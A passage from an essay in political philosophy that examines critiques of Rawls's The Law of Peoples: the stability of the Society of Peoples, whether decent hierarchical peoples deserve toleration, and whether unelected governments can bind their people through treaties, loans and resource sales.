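Now suppose that twenty years later the neighbour is strong enough to take all the water it wants without fear of retaliation. If the treaty was a modus vivendi, the neighbour will break it, because only the balance of power made compliance worthwhile. If both sides accepted the terms as fair, the neighbour will keep the treaty, and Rawls would call the arrangement stable "for the right reasons" (pp. 44–45). While power stays balanced, an observer might see no difference between the two cases, since both governments would keep to their shares in either one.

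Rawls thinks peoples will usually follow the principles because these suit their fundamental interests and because each wants to be known as trustworthy (p. 125). Stability rests only "in part" on allegiance to the principles themselves (p. 45), but he thinks that allegiance could grow. When peoples see each other keeping the rules over time, and evidently meaning to, they come to trust one another and eventually accept the rules as an ideal of conduct (p. 44). A modus vivendi can thus develop into a moral principle, as religious toleration in Europe did after beginning as a truce between hostile faiths (p. 113).

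David Reidy, in *Moral Psychology, Stability and The Law of Peoples* (2017), connects this account with the moral psychology behind the stability argument in *A Theory of Justice*, in which citizens acquire a sense of justice by growing up under just institutions. Rawls admits that this process is weaker between peoples, because they share fewer institutions and feel less affinity for one another (pp. 18, 112). He asks only that each people's allegiance be "sufficient", and he says that history must confirm his conjecture that it will be (p. 45).

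### Does the peace among democracies extend to decent peoples?

Rawls's historical evidence is the democratic peace, the finding that established democracies rarely or never fight one another. He explains it by saying that liberal peoples are satisfied (pp. 46–48). They can get what they need through trade, they have no state religion to spread, and their pride does not depend on ruling others. He admits that real democracies fall short, citing the American role in overthrowing elected governments in Chile, Guatemala and Iran (p. 53).

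Walter Riker (2009), in *The Democratic Peace is Not Democratic*, asks whether the democratic peace could include decent societies. He cites a study of pairs of countries from 1946 to 1986 that found 32 wars in more than 29,000 yearly observations, none of them between two democracies. He argues that most explanations of this pattern do not depend on elections as such. A decent society can also have satisfied members, constitutional limits on its rulers and a habit of settling disputes by compromise. The theory that leaders avoid war because voters may remove them applies less well to decent societies, because the consultation hierarchy filters the opinions that reach the rulers and ordinary members may have little say in who rules. Riker says he does not know whether the peace would extend to decent societies if fear of voters were its only cause.

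Rawls has to argue mainly from the definition of a decent society, and one of his few historical examples is awkward. He suggests that eighteenth-century Britain was decent because it had a constitution, some representation and some respect for human rights. But Britain fought France for an empire in the Seven Years' War, a war Rawls himself mentions (p. 54), so either Britain was not decent or decent societies can be aggressive after all.

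Even for democracies, the absence of war is not enough for Rawls's argument, because a country that never attacks its neighbours may still break its agreements with them, for example by exceeding its fishing quotas. The political scientist Michael Doyle, whose research on the democratic peace Rawls cites, discussed this problem in a 2023 lecture. In its summary, the American Academy in Berlin (2023) notes that Rawls's standards for foreign policy are more demanding than those usually associated with the democratic peace, and asks whether "liberal peoples" in his sense exist.

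### Could the Society of Peoples slide into a modus vivendi?

In *The Instability of The Law of Peoples and a Suggested Remedy*, Lavender McKittrick-Sweitzer (2019) argues that Rawls's arrangement could decay into the balance of forces he wanted to avoid. She imagines Haplessburg, a country that joins a cooperative scheme because it lacks natural resources. It gains supplies and protection, but it bargains from a weak position and grows more dependent with each round. Eventually it is too dependent to leave, even when the terms no longer benefit it. She says Rawls's principles do little to prevent this between countries that are already liberal or decent.

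Her second concern, taken from Pogge, is assurance. A people that accepts burdens needs to know that the others will accept them too. The principles require peoples to keep their treaties but specify no consequence for breaking them. Since respect for human rights protects a country from sanctions (p. 80), one that respects them might break a treaty without penalty. Peoples that fear for their survival would then put safety ahead of shared values.

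McKittrick-Sweitzer illustrates the danger with an "aggressive state" that respects human rights but threatens to invade its neighbour unless the neighbour hands over natural resources for nothing. On her reading, the neighbour may not use sanctions or force until it is attacked. She would allow sanctions, and in grave cases military force, against any country that imposes unjust inequalities on another. She would also open the public debate on international principles to reasonable citizens of every state, not just to representatives of liberal and decent peoples.

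A defender of Rawls can answer the case of the aggressive state fairly easily. Such a state is an outlaw if it would go to war for its own advantage, whatever its record on human rights (p. 90). Rawls lets well-ordered peoples go to war when they reasonably believe that an outlaw's expansionist policies seriously endanger their security (pp. 90–91). In a footnote he extends this permission to a liberal people under harsh pressure to accept terms that no self-respecting people could accept (p. 48), which closely matches the victim's position. Well-ordered peoples may also deny outlaws economic assistance and exclude them from beneficial arrangements (p. 93). The wording of page 80 does support McKittrick-Sweitzer, but the book is consistent only if that passage is read as protecting a society's domestic institutions and not its threats against others.

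Haplessburg is a more serious difficulty. Terms that a country accepts only out of weakness fail the standard of reciprocity, and Rawls says that peoples must correct any unjustified distributive effects of their common organisations (pp. 43, 115). But he does not say who decides that an effect is unjustified, or who makes the richer members correct it. When he discusses trade, he assumes that large economies will not try to monopolise the market (p. 43).

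A people can want proof that others are complying without treating the agreement as a modus vivendi. Rawls never asked peoples to keep terms that everyone else ignores (p. 25). Kazanistan may install gauges along the river, and may stop observing its quota if its neighbour drains the water. Unlike a party to a modus vivendi, it would never cheat first, even if it could take more water undetected. Rawls's theory therefore leaves room for inspection and penalties between members, although he designed neither. McKittrick-Sweitzer's remedy would supply penalties, but somebody would still have to judge which inequalities are unjust. If the strongest members were the judges, they could use the new power against countries like Haplessburg.

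## Is it consistent for liberals to tolerate governments that deny equal rights?

Rawls's critics object to making a decent people an equal member of the Society of Peoples, with a share in writing its rules, though few of them want anyone to invade Kazanistan. Liberals believe that all persons are free and equal, but a decent government openly denies that status to some of the people it rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Justice*, the difficulty affects liberal thought about international affairs in general. Liberals hold that luck cannot justify unequal treatment, yet they have traditionally guaranteed equality only inside the borders of a state. A girl born to a Christian family in Kazanistan did not choose where to be born, but she cannot become a senior judge there unless she changes her religion.

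### Toleration at home and abroad

Rawls argues for international toleration partly by analogy (pp. 59–60). A liberal society respects its citizens' religions and philosophies as long as citizens pursue them in ways compatible with a just constitution. Similarly, he says, liberal peoples should respect a non-liberal society that meets certain conditions at home and honours a just law among peoples.

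Kok-Chor Tan (2005), in *International Toleration*, replies that tolerating non-liberal beliefs at home is different in kind from tolerating a decent people's non-liberal politics. A liberal state tolerates a church that bars women from its priesthood, but it would not tolerate a party that tried to bar them from parliament. Rawls himself wrote that doctrines which cannot support a democratic society are not reasonable (pp. 172–173). Tan's earlier review of Rawls's book, *Critical Notice* (2001), recalled Robert Frost's joke about the liberal who cannot take his own side in a quarrel.

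Tan also argues that people lose far more by leaving a country than by leaving a church, since emigrants may lose their language, family and friends. If a Christian lawyer left Kazanistan because she could not become a judge there, the 1951 Refugee Convention would not help her, since it covers people with a well-founded fear of persecution and nobody is persecuting her. Tan adds that other countries could not call her a refugee without implying that her own state had treated her unjustly, and under Rawls's theory they cannot say that about a decent people.

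He is right that emigration protects people much less than leaving a church does. But part of the fault lies with the countries that refuse to admit her, and they could correct it without any change in Kazanistan. Because the right to leave is weak, there is reason to ask more of a decent government at home, but this weakness does not rule out such a government being an equal.

The philosopher Thomas Pogge also raised the main charge, that Rawls applies one standard at home and another abroad. In *Rawls on International Justice*, Pogge (2001) asked why Rawls accommodates non-liberal societies but not non-liberals at home. Thomas Porter (2012), in *Rawls, reasonableness, and international toleration*, answers that a single principle covers both. On his account, liberals owe a justification to anyone who complies with the liberal principles that apply to them. If a fully liberal justification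 is unacceptable to some who comply, liberals must look for one that they can accept.

A devout citizen may think the state should promote her faith but still keep to a constitution that forbids it. Liberals owe her reasons for the constitution that do not require her to give up her religion. The party that wants to bar women from parliament rejects the constitution itself, so on Porter's principle liberals owe it no such reasons. For a whole people, the relevant principles are those that govern relations between peoples, such as keeping treaties, not attacking others and honouring human rights. Kazanistan complies with these, so liberals owe it a justification that it can accept. Porter argues that Rawls did not first decide which societies deserve toleration and then weaken his principles to suit them.

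This is a good answer to the charge of a double standard, but it depends heavily on which principles "apply". If every government must give its people equal political rights, Kazanistan is breaking the rules just as the party is. Pietro Maffettone, who thinks Porter's answer is strong, concedes in *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples* that it leaves this question open. Tan's objection therefore convinces only those who already believe that liberal principles of government bind every society, which Rawls denies. Even if the analogy failed, Rawls could still argue that contempt between peoples does harm, because that argument does not rely on any comparison with churches or citizens.

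### Representatives for peoples, none for persons

Cosmopolitans have a more basic complaint, that the original position contains the wrong parties. Pogge (2004), in *The Incoherence Between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, compares whose interests count in Rawls's two theories. Individual citizens' interests count within a society, but between societies the interests that count are those of liberal and decent peoples in their independence, their equality with other peoples and the stability of their own political order. The parties choosing international principles therefore consider the stability of the order that bars the Christian lawyer from being a judge, but not her wish to become one.

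Many cosmopolitans would put representatives of all the world's individuals behind a single veil of ignorance, so that they would not know which country the people they represented lived in. Tan argues that these representatives would insist on liberal rights everywhere, because everybody has an interest in being free to form an idea of a good life, pursue it and change it. Charles Beitz, Andrew Kuper and Simon Caney have made versions of the same criticism.

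Tan says he is concerned with dissenters and does not want to force liberal values on people who are content without them. He imagines a woman in a decent society who questions her subordinate position but may do so only through the male heads of households or the religious leaders who speak for her group. The hierarchy she objects to would then control her only means of objecting. Rawls says that most of the people representing women must be women (p. 110), which rules out this arrangement. But it doesn't help a dissenter who objects that the official groups are the wrong ones, such as someone who has left the religion the law assigned him to.

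Rawls replies that a single original position for individuals begs the question. Beitz suspects that Rawls did the same by starting with a "pre-theoretical" conviction that decent peoples deserve toleration and building a theory to fit it, although a theory of justice ought to test such convictions. Each side can fairly accuse the other of assuming what it needs to prove, so the accusation doesn't settle the dispute.

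Samuel Freeman, a philosopher sympathetic to Rawls, tries to do without either assumption. As Tan reports his argument, the representatives of liberal peoples care only about justice in their own societies. They will want other societies to be at least decent, because governments that violate basic rights at home have often been dangerous to their neighbours. They gain nothing more by requiring every society to be liberal. Tan accepts that this may follow from Rawls's set-up, but he rejects the set-up. He argues that if liberalism is about the well-being of individuals, individuals should have representatives.

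Defenders of Rawls therefore need a reason for caring about peoples that someone who cares about individuals could accept, and they usually offer self-determination. David Reidy, whom Shang quotes, argues that the members of a decent society have made its political order theirs by exercising their moral judgement within it, so outsiders who force a change override that judgement, even if the change is an improvement.

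Maffettone adds that a group's right to govern itself can rest entirely on what self-government does for its members as individuals, so it need not belong to a collective being over and above them. Rawls's theory of domestic justice does not mention individuals' interest in self-government. Maffettone thinks this is because the theory imagines a closed society with no neighbours, where nobody needs to worry about foreigners taking decisions away from them. Once there are other societies, citizens would probably want their own community to govern itself. Maffettone presents this as a conjecture about how to read Rawls, and admits that he has not shown how much weight the interest deserves.

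Two of Maffettone's examples show how international guarantees would reduce self-determination even among liberal peoples. Suppose all liberal peoples adopt Rawls's principle that economic inequalities must benefit the worst off, and write it into international law. If the voters of one country later prefer a different principle, they can no longer choose it by themselves. Or suppose a country that suffers repeated terrorist attacks wants to restrict speech that indirectly supports the terrorists. If international law protects free speech, other peoples will have a say in that decision. Maffettone argues that cosmopolitans must take this loss of self-determination into account before moving every liberal right to the international level, though he does not claim that self-government must always take priority.

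These examples, however, are about voters. Citizens of a democracy lose control that they shared equally when it gives up a decision, but when a decent government does the same, the loss falls mainly on its rulers and the groups they listen to, and the Christian lawyer may well gain. How far self-determination supports equal standing for a decent people therefore depends on how much its members take part in governing it. Rawls requires them to have a substantial role (p. 61), but for many of them it is much smaller than a voter's.

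A reader who accepts Tan's starting point will conclude that a government which denies equal rights cannot be an equal member of a just international order. Rawls rejects the starting point, so he is not contradicting himself. Nor does everyone who criticises him on behalf of individuals reach Tan's conclusion. Responding to Rawls's 1993 lecture, Pogge, in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, agreed with him that a just world order can contain non-liberal societies, and that the main thing to demand of their institutions at home is that they secure human rights. (Much of Pogge's and Tan's criticism concerns the division of wealth between rich and poor countries, but Tan himself points out that a government could accept equality there while rejecting liberal rights at home.)

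Some writers complain that decent peoples are also missing from the original position. Yusheng Tan (2024), in *The Dilemma of Realistic Utopia*, objects that liberal peoples choose the principles based on their own interests, and decent peoples can then only accept or reject them. He concludes that decent peoples' equality is superficial. Catherine Audard (2006), in *Peace or Justice?*, notes that cultural relativists such as John Gray and Barry Hindess similarly charge Rawls with extending a Western model to everyone else.

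This criticism matters for co-authorship because someone who can only accept or reject a finished text has not helped to write it. It is strongest against the eight principles, which decent peoples do receive ready-made. But no real government is in the original position. When liberal and decent peoples negotiate a treaty, Rawls's third principle makes each of them a party to any agreement that binds it.

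### Must a decent people oppress?

In *Political Liberalism*, his book on how citizens with different beliefs can share one constitution, Rawls wrote that a society can keep everyone loyal to a single religion or philosophy only through the oppressive use of state power. The philosopher Blain Neufeld asks how a decent people can then exist at all. As Maffettone sets out the argument, a decent people takes its idea of justice from one religion or philosophy, but it also has religious minorities and dissenters, and there is no reason to think they will disappear. By Rawls's own account it would need oppression to hold together, yet he describes Kazanistan's minorities as loyal and well treated by its government. Caney has raised a similar objection.

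This criticism would be the most damaging if it were correct. Rawls asks liberals to respect decent peoples, and Maffettone accepts that liberals could hardly respect a society that oppressed its own people.

His defence begins with the meaning of "oppressive". A law that makes all children go to school overrides parents who want to keep them at home for religious reasons. It reduces differences between people by force, but most of us would not call it oppression. To tell oppression from ordinary law, we need a standard for how a state should use its power. In a liberal society the standard is the familiar liberal rights, and no government could keep all its citizens loyal to one doctrine without violating them. Neufeld's conclusion about Kazanistan follows only if those rights should also be the standard there, which is the point in dispute.

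Maffettone also asks where deep disagreement comes from. Rawls thought that people who are free to read, argue and worship as they like will reach different conclusions, even when all of them reason well. People might be less divided about religion and morality under decent institutions, which allow less freedom, and the government might need less force to preserve the official view. Maffettone does not suggest that such a society would have no disagreement, or that its government could simply suppress any that remained.

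A critic could use the second argument against Rawls. If the people of Kazanistan agree with each other because the government decides what they may publish, their agreement is weak evidence that they freely support the government. Tan says he would be suspicious of any society without open dissent, since it may be a tyranny that has indoctrinated its members.

The first argument clears Rawls of contradicting himself, but it can't let each society set its own standard for oppression, because then every dictator would pass. Rawls needs a standard that is neither specifically liberal nor up to the government concerned, and his list of human rights and the duty to answer dissenters provide one. He also says that a doctrine allowing some liberty of conscience, but not equal liberty, lies between the reasonable and the fully unreasonable (p. 74). A government that preserved its official faith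 by persecuting other believers, or by punishing dissenters instead of answering them, would fail Rawls's test and lose its claim to equal standing. One can reach that conclusion without assuming that all societies should be liberal. But Neufeld has not shown that every possible decent people must persecute believers or punish dissenters in this way.

### How short can the list of rights be?

Shang argues that Rawls's standard protects too little, given Rawls's own reasons for respecting decent peoples. Rawls holds that such a people deserves respect because its members can object to what the government does, receive a serious answer and so change their society over time. But his list of human rights leaves out free expression, peaceful assembly and association, which people normally need in order to object. Shang concludes that Rawls's category includes both societies that listen to dissent,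 which deserve respect, and societies that repress it, which deserve condemnation. Shang proposes to separate the two and to revise both the list of rights and the limits on forceful intervention.

Rawls has a partial defence, because he requires governments to consult their people as well as respect human rights. A government that silenced all its critics would fail the consultation requirement even if it honoured every right on his list. It would be at best a benevolent absolutism, which has no share in making the rules, so full standing already requires some freedom to dissent.

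However, Rawls lets a society confine dissent to "some point in the procedure of consultation" (p. 72). A government could give the fishermen's association a full and courteous reply in the assembly, then arrest a fisherman who held up a placard outside. The six guidelines don't clearly forbid this. Adding rights of expression and assembly would close the gap without requiring elections, and Rawls seems to have little reason to refuse, since he relies on dissent to reform decent societies. The change would make equal standing harder for non-liberal societies to get, but still possible.

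Other critics, including the philosopher Allen Buchanan, think the list is much too short in general. Rawls replies that human rights in his sense are "a special class of urgent rights" (p. 79), whose violation both liberal and decent peoples condemn. They are not a complete account of what a government owes its people. He keeps the list short because these rights are meant to limit a government's claim to be left alone.

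Reidy argues that if a longer list made universal suffrage a condition of being left alone, England and the United States would have had no right against foreign intervention at the end of the nineteenth century, when women could not vote in national elections. He adds that, if the list were demanding enough, other countries might even now be entitled to press the United States to reform its campaign finance.

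The example works only if human rights and intervention are as closely linked as Reidy supposes. In Beitz's view, as Tan explains it, human rights mark the moral limits of sovereignty, and whether outsiders may enforce them is a separate question. On this view, a foreign critic in 1900 could have called Britain's exclusion of women a violation of their human rights even if no foreign state had a right to blockade British ports. Rawls partly separates the two as well, since he reserves force for grave cases (p. 81).

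If Beitz is right, the fear of war is no longer a reason to keep the list of human rights short. But Rawls also uses the list to decide which societies may belong to the Society of Peoples, so it matters a great deal which rights are added. Kazanistan could accept freedom of assembly and remain the kind of society Rawls describes, but an equal right to hold office would make it a different kind of society. A critic who adds that right excludes decent hierarchical peoples by definition, and still has to explain why unequal access to office should disqualify a government from being treated as an equal abroad.

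### Refusing respect without using force

Many liberals are attracted to a position between Rawls's equal membership and a policy of intervention. On this view, a government can lack equal standing without that giving anyone a right to coerce it. Tan defends a version of this view. He borrows the philosopher Will Kymlicka's distinction between making a judgement and enforcing it, and argues that Rawls's theory of toleration is mainly about which judgements liberal peoples may make.

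Tan thinks a liberal government should say that Kazanistan's constitution is unjust. Before using force, it would have to meet many further conditions, including proper authority, a right intention, a reasonable chance of success, harm proportionate to the good achieved, and the failure of every peaceful alternative. A war over an unequal rule about who may be a judge would hardly ever meet them. Tan therefore expects cosmopolitans and followers of Rawls to disagree very little in practice about when to go to war.

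They disagree much more about peaceful pressure. Tan would let liberal governments use trade incentives, educational exchanges and public criticism to encourage reform, and he approves of the European Union's practice of admitting only countries that carry out liberal democratic reforms. He thinks liberal societies should be open to criticism too, so that the United Nations could properly discuss the American death penalty. Rawls lets private citizens do some of this, but Tan says that doesn't address the question, which is what international institutions should do.

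It is hard to refuse respect without coercing. Tan's peaceful methods include trade "disincentives under appropriate conditions", and Rawls counts economic and diplomatic pressure as sanctions (p. 59). A country that declines the European Union's terms can carry on much as before, but one that loses its main export market because it won't change its constitution has suffered something closer to coercion, even without military force. Anyone who holds the middle position has to say where withholding a benefit becomes coercion.

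Rawls would object to the position even if it involved no pressure. He opposes sanctions on decent peoples because some of their institutions deserve respect, as well as because of the danger of error and arrogance (pp. 83–84). He also expects respect to encourage reform, whereas Tan hopes that withholding membership will do so. Neither offers much evidence. A disadvantage of Tan's policy is that a government that consults its people and answers dissenters gets no more recognition than one that does neither, although outsiders might treat the two differently in other ways.

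The middle position has less practical effect on rule-making than one might expect. Tan would not expel non-liberal governments from the United Nations, because "illegitimate states must still be spoken to". He understands membership in the Society of Peoples as a moral status, not a seat in an organisation. A government without that status could still negotiate and sign a treaty, but it could not claim a right to help draft it, and other countries would not have to accept that it properly represents its people.

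In his 2001 review, Tan says that liberals should regard their accommodation of non-liberal states as a modus vivendi. Doing so would have a serious drawback, because a government that expects its partner to honour a treaty only while it is convenient has good reason to prepare for a breach. But the middle position does not require liberals to take this view. A person can be obliged to keep a promise to someone he neither admires nor thinks fit to share in running his affairs. Likewise, a liberal government could tell Kazanistan that it has no right to equal membership and still keep to its own share of the river in a year when it could safely take more.

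## Can an unelected government bind the people it rules?

Nigeria joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 1 January 1995 under Sani Abacha, a general who had seized power little more than a year earlier. Myanmar's military junta and President Suharto of Indonesia brought their countries in on the same day. In *Freedom from Poverty As a Human Right*, Pogge lists these accessions and says that ruling a population by force of arms does not give someone the right to consent on its behalf.

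All three signatures are legally binding, because any state may make treaties, whoever governs it. Morally, though, each looks like one group promising what belongs to another. Rawls's principle that a people is a party to any agreement that binds it faces the same difficulty, because it assumes that somebody can speak for a people that does not vote.

### Selling and borrowing in a people's name

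According to Pogge, other states recognise any group that controls most of the means of coercion in a country, however it took power and however it uses it. They thereby grant the group four powers, which he calls privileges:

- the resource privilege, to sell the country's natural resources so that the buyer legally owns them everywhere;
- the borrowing privilege, to take loans that the country must repay;
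- the treaty privilege, to bind the present and future population by treaty;
- the arms privilege, to spend state funds on the weapons it needs to stay in power.

Pogge compares a junta with a gang that overpowers the guards of a warehouse. The gang can sell the goods, but the buyer merely possesses stolen property. A junta that overpowers an elected government and sells the country's oil, however, gives the buyer full ownership, which foreign courts and police will protect.

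He also argues that the privileges encourage people to seize power. When he wrote, Nigeria was exporting about two million barrels of oil a day, worth 50 to 100 million dollars, and military strongmen had ruled it for 28 of the previous 36 years. Whoever controlled the government could use the oil money to pay soldiers and stay in power. Loans have a similar effect. A dictator can borrow more cheaply when the whole country is liable than when he alone is, and his debts then weaken the democratic government that replaces him. A government that refuses to pay them loses its own access to credit, so few refuse. The Carnegie Council describes sovereign debt as an obligation of the government as a whole, and says officials in a dictatorship manage it much as the executive and legislature do in a democracy.

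In *Achieving Democracy* (2001), Pogge proposed that new democracies amend their constitutions to bar any future unconstitutional government from borrowing in the country's name or selling its public property. Banks would then know that lending to the next dictator was unsafe. Somebody would have to decide which governments were unconstitutional, and Pogge notes that foreign governments may be reluctant to condemn a junta they find friendly or helped to install.

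The argument about incentives applies less well to the treaty privilege. Promising not to test a weapon doesn't give a ruler money to pay his soldiers, unless the other side pays him for the promise. But the complaint that he is committing other people without their permission is just as strong.

*Property Rights and the Resource Curse* (Wenar 2008) argues that a government needs its people's authorisation to sell their country's natural resources. The main human rights treaties declare that peoples may freely dispose of their natural wealth. If the oil of Equatorial Guinea belongs to its people, then Teodoro Obiang, who has ruled there since 1979, needs their authorisation to sell it. Wenar counts silence as authorisation only if the people can find out about the sales, can stop them without severe consequences, and are not subject to extreme manipulation by the seller.

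Wenar interprets these conditions leniently. Citizens need some press freedom and must be able to protest without fear of prison or death, but an unelected consultative legislature, or even occasions for presenting petitions, could be enough to let them object. He treats the worst possible score for civil liberties or political rights from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries every year, as evidence that a country fails the conditions. He calculated that, by this measure, more than one in eight barrels of the oil that the United States imported was stolen.

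A 2015 post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians objected that he should have asked why resources belong to a people and not, for example, to the woman who finds gold in her back garden. If the gold is hers, a dictator who sells it is still selling stolen property, but he has stolen it from her rather than from the nation.

Wenar limits his claim to resource sales. He says it is a separate question whether the same regime may issue currency, keep order or defend the territory, because sovereignty "no longer comes all in a piece". If he is right, a government could lack the authority to sell oil and still have the authority to sign some treaties.

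### Odious debt

Under the doctrine of odious debt, a people should not have to repay certain loans taken out by its rulers. Alexander Sack, a Russian jurist in exile, set out the doctrine in a 1927 treatise. In its usual modern form, a debt is odious if the population did not consent to it and did not benefit from it, and if the lender knew this. Such a debt binds only the regime that incurred it and lapses when that regime falls.

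The best-known case is the Tinoco arbitration of 1923. Federico Tinoco took power in Costa Rica by a coup in 1917 and fled in 1919. The restored government cancelled his contracts, and Britain brought a claim on behalf of the Royal Bank of Canada, which had lent to him. The arbitrator, former US president William Howard Taft, held that Tinoco's government could bind Costa Rica even though it was unconstitutional and Britain had never recognised it. But he rejected the bank's claim because the bank had known that Tinoco wanted the money for his own use abroad.

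States and courts have not accepted the doctrine of odious debt as settled law. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, some American officials suggested that Saddam Hussein's debts were odious. The main creditor governments eventually cancelled 80 per cent of what Iraq owed them, but on the ground that Iraq could not afford to pay.

Sack's doctrine does not release a people from every debt that an unelected ruler incurs. If a dictator borrows to build a harbour and does build it, the people still owe the money. Whether they are bound therefore depends on what the ruler agreed to as well as how he came to power.

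### What can a state's consent confer?

*The Kantian Theory of International Law* (Tesón 1992) defends Kant's idea that international law and domestic justice are fundamentally connected. On this view, a government acts internationally as the agent of its citizens and has no rights apart from theirs. An agent nobody appointed cannot commit anyone, so a dictator's signature on a treaty does not by itself give his subjects, or a democratic government that succeeds him, a moral reason to keep it.

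A democracy still has reasons to keep a treaty with a dictator. Its own voters authorised its signature, and breaking the treaty might start a war or injure the people whom the dictator misrepresents. The treaty might also stand until those people are free to reject it. Wenar points out that under American commercial law, a thief has no title to pass on, but someone who obtained goods by deception or duress has a title that is good until the owner cancels it. A treaty made by an unrepresentative government might be like the second kind of title.

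Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, ask what gives bodies such as the WTO and the UN Security Council the right to make rules. One traditional answer is that states created them by consent, using proper legal procedures. Buchanan and Keohane reply that many states are undemocratic and systematically violate their citizens' human rights, and so are illegitimate. The consent of such states cannot transfer legitimacy, "for the simple reason that there is no legitimacy to transfer".

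Buchanan and Keohane argue against requiring every state's consent, even to protect weak states from strong ones, because tyrannies could then deny legitimacy to a valuable institution. They add that weak states usually have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than within them.

Buchanan and Keohane treat the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights as normally necessary for an international institution's legitimacy, but never sufficient. A poor democracy can hardly afford to stay out of the WTO, so its consent is not fully voluntary. Voters also have very little control over officials in Geneva, who are many steps of delegation away from them, and their governments have little reason to consider foreigners' interests. To be legitimate, an institution must also avoid persistent serious injustice, do better than the feasible alternatives, and act with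 integrity.

The argument is about a right to rule, and most treaties contain no claim that strong. If an institution has that right, its members have reasons to comply whether or not a particular rule is good. Philosophers call these content-independent reasons. An agency that can rewrite its rules every year needs this kind of authority, but a treaty with one fixed ban may not, because the parties may have good reason to obey the ban whoever wrote it.

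Thomas Christiano, a democratic theorist at the University of Arizona, gives state consent a larger role. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legitimate Political Authority in International Institutions*, he and Stefan Sciaraffa explain his view that states are far more responsive to the people they govern than any other institution in international politics, and that almost all states are responsive to some degree. He concludes that international institutions are legitimate to the extent that highly representative states, mostly democracies, agree to them in fair negotiations, and that the institutions do not systematically undermine basic human interests and rights. Martí, in *Symposium on Thomas Christiano's Views on the Legitimacy of the International Order*, calls this model a fair democratic association of states.

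Christiano accepts that an international order with many unrepresentative members and unequal bargaining power is not very legitimate, though it may have some legitimacy. An unelected government that listens to its people would contribute more to that legitimacy than one that doesn't. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, goes further and argues that international law can have some legitimacy because of the good it does, even if it is neither democratic nor the product of a free and fair agreement.

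### Tests that an unelected government might pass

Thomas Hobbes probably gave the oldest defence of unelected rulers. He argued that a crowd becomes a single people only when it has a representative, so whoever holds sovereign power speaks for everyone under it. Few philosophers still accept this test, because any dictator who keeps order passes it, and more recent accounts have stricter requirements.

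Rawls would ask whether the government is decent. If Kazanistan, his imagined example of a decent society, wanted a foreign loan, its merchants' association could ask through the consultation hierarchy who would repay it, and could reject an evasive answer. Rawls also has a reason for letting a government bind future generations, which is that a people takes responsibility for its territory in perpetuity through its government, and without a responsible agent the land would deteriorate (p. 8). This explains why a people needs an agent, but not why that agent should be an unelected government. The decency test is weakest on foreign policy, since a treaty would bind Kazanistan's Christians even though they had less say in it than their Muslim neighbours.

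Allen Buchanan judges governments mainly by how they treat people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* lists him among those who define legitimacy as minimal justice. In *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination* (2004), he argues that other states should recognise a government only if it protects basic human rights at home, respects them abroad, and did not come to power by overthrowing a legitimate government. He adds that a government needs democratic authorisation if its society is able to give it. An unelected government can therefore meet his standard while a country is emerging from civil war and cannot yet hold elections, but not in a stable, well-organised state.

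The political theorist Anna Stilz argues in *Territorial Sovereignty* (2019) that a state must secure basic justice and also reflect its people's shared will to govern themselves together. On this view, the Western Allies would have wronged West Germans by annexing their country after 1945, however well they governed it. Her account does not rule out such a shared will under institutions without competitive elections. But outsiders could not infer it simply from the absence of protest, since people also stay quiet when they are forbidden to speak or organise.

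Philip Pettit's test is the hardest for an unelected government to pass. He belongs to the republican tradition, in which people are unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. In "A Republican Law of Peoples" (2010), Pettit argues that peoples with effective and representative states should prevent any of them from dominating another, and should help other peoples acquire such states. A state represents its people if they share equally in controlling it. In later work he suggests checking this by asking whether citizens who lose a political argument can regard the result as bad luck rather than the work of a hostile will above them. Pettit relies on both elections and regular chances to challenge decisions. By his standard, a ruler who consults widely but can ignore the answer still dominates the people, even if he rules kindly.

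These tests differ in what they measure. Protecting people's rights may justify a government in keeping order, since chaos would be worse, but it is a much weaker justification for committing their grandchildren to thirty years of debt repayments. The people need some say in a commitment like that, as Rawls, Stilz and Pettit require to different degrees. How much say they need may depend on what the government is promising.

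### A loan and a promise not to build

Suppose an unelected government that rules 50 million people borrows 10 billion dollars at 5 per cent interest, with the principal due in a single sum after ten years. The interest comes to half a billion dollars a year, so the country must pay 15 billion in all, or 300 dollars per inhabitant. The government spends 2 billion on a harbour and 8 billion on palaces and secret police.

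Before the loan, the people owed the lenders nothing. Their debt depends entirely on the government's signature, so if the government had no authority to sign for them, nothing else makes them liable, though it might be fair for them to pay for the harbour because they use it. The Carnegie Council's *Fairness in Sovereign Debt* notes that debt crises can also reduce citizens' control over their own affairs by making countries more dependent on international institutions and the conditions they impose.

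Suppose the same government promises a neighbouring country not to build a machine that would earn 10 billion dollars but has a one in a hundred chance of causing an accident that kills a million foreigners. The people it rules already had a duty not to impose such a risk, and the promise only puts that duty in writing and perhaps adds inspectors. The promise needs less authorisation than the loan because less of the obligation depends on the government's signature.

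A critic who says that a government with no right to speak for its people has no right to give up the machine for them should also object to its building the machine, which would expose them to an accident and to their neighbours' anger. If nobody has authority to decide, the country should neither take on the debt nor build the machine.

Forgone benefits make the comparison harder. Ten billion dollars is 200 dollars a person, and a family that goes without that money may not care whether it lost it to a bank or to a treaty. In a related argument, Christiano and Sciaraffa respond to some theorists who say that international bodies need less justification than states because they often lift duties instead of imposing them. Christiano and Sciaraffa doubt that this matters much when the bodies' decisions profoundly affect how well people live.

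Still, people are not entitled to every benefit they could obtain. A town that could save 10 billion dollars by dumping poison into a river has no right to those savings. The machine is similar as long as the danger is serious. If the chance of an accident were one in ten million, the average toll would be a tenth of one death. Countries routinely take that much risk when they build dams or ship chemicals. The people could then reasonably claim the 10 billion, and a government that gave it up would be giving away something that belonged to them.

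The treaty might also ban more than the danger requires. Suppose 4 of the 10 billion dollars would come from a safe version of the machine, which the negotiators also banned because a single rule was simpler to write. The duty not to endanger others explains why the people must forgo 6 billion, but not the other 4. If inspectors cannot tell the two versions apart, part of that loss may be necessary for the ban to work, much as careful drivers accept a speed limit they could safely exceed. If inspectors can tell them apart, the extra sacrifice needs authorisation, as the loan does. A ban that stops one country but allows its neighbour to build an equally dangerous machine also needs authorisation, since the danger alone cannot justify treating them differently.

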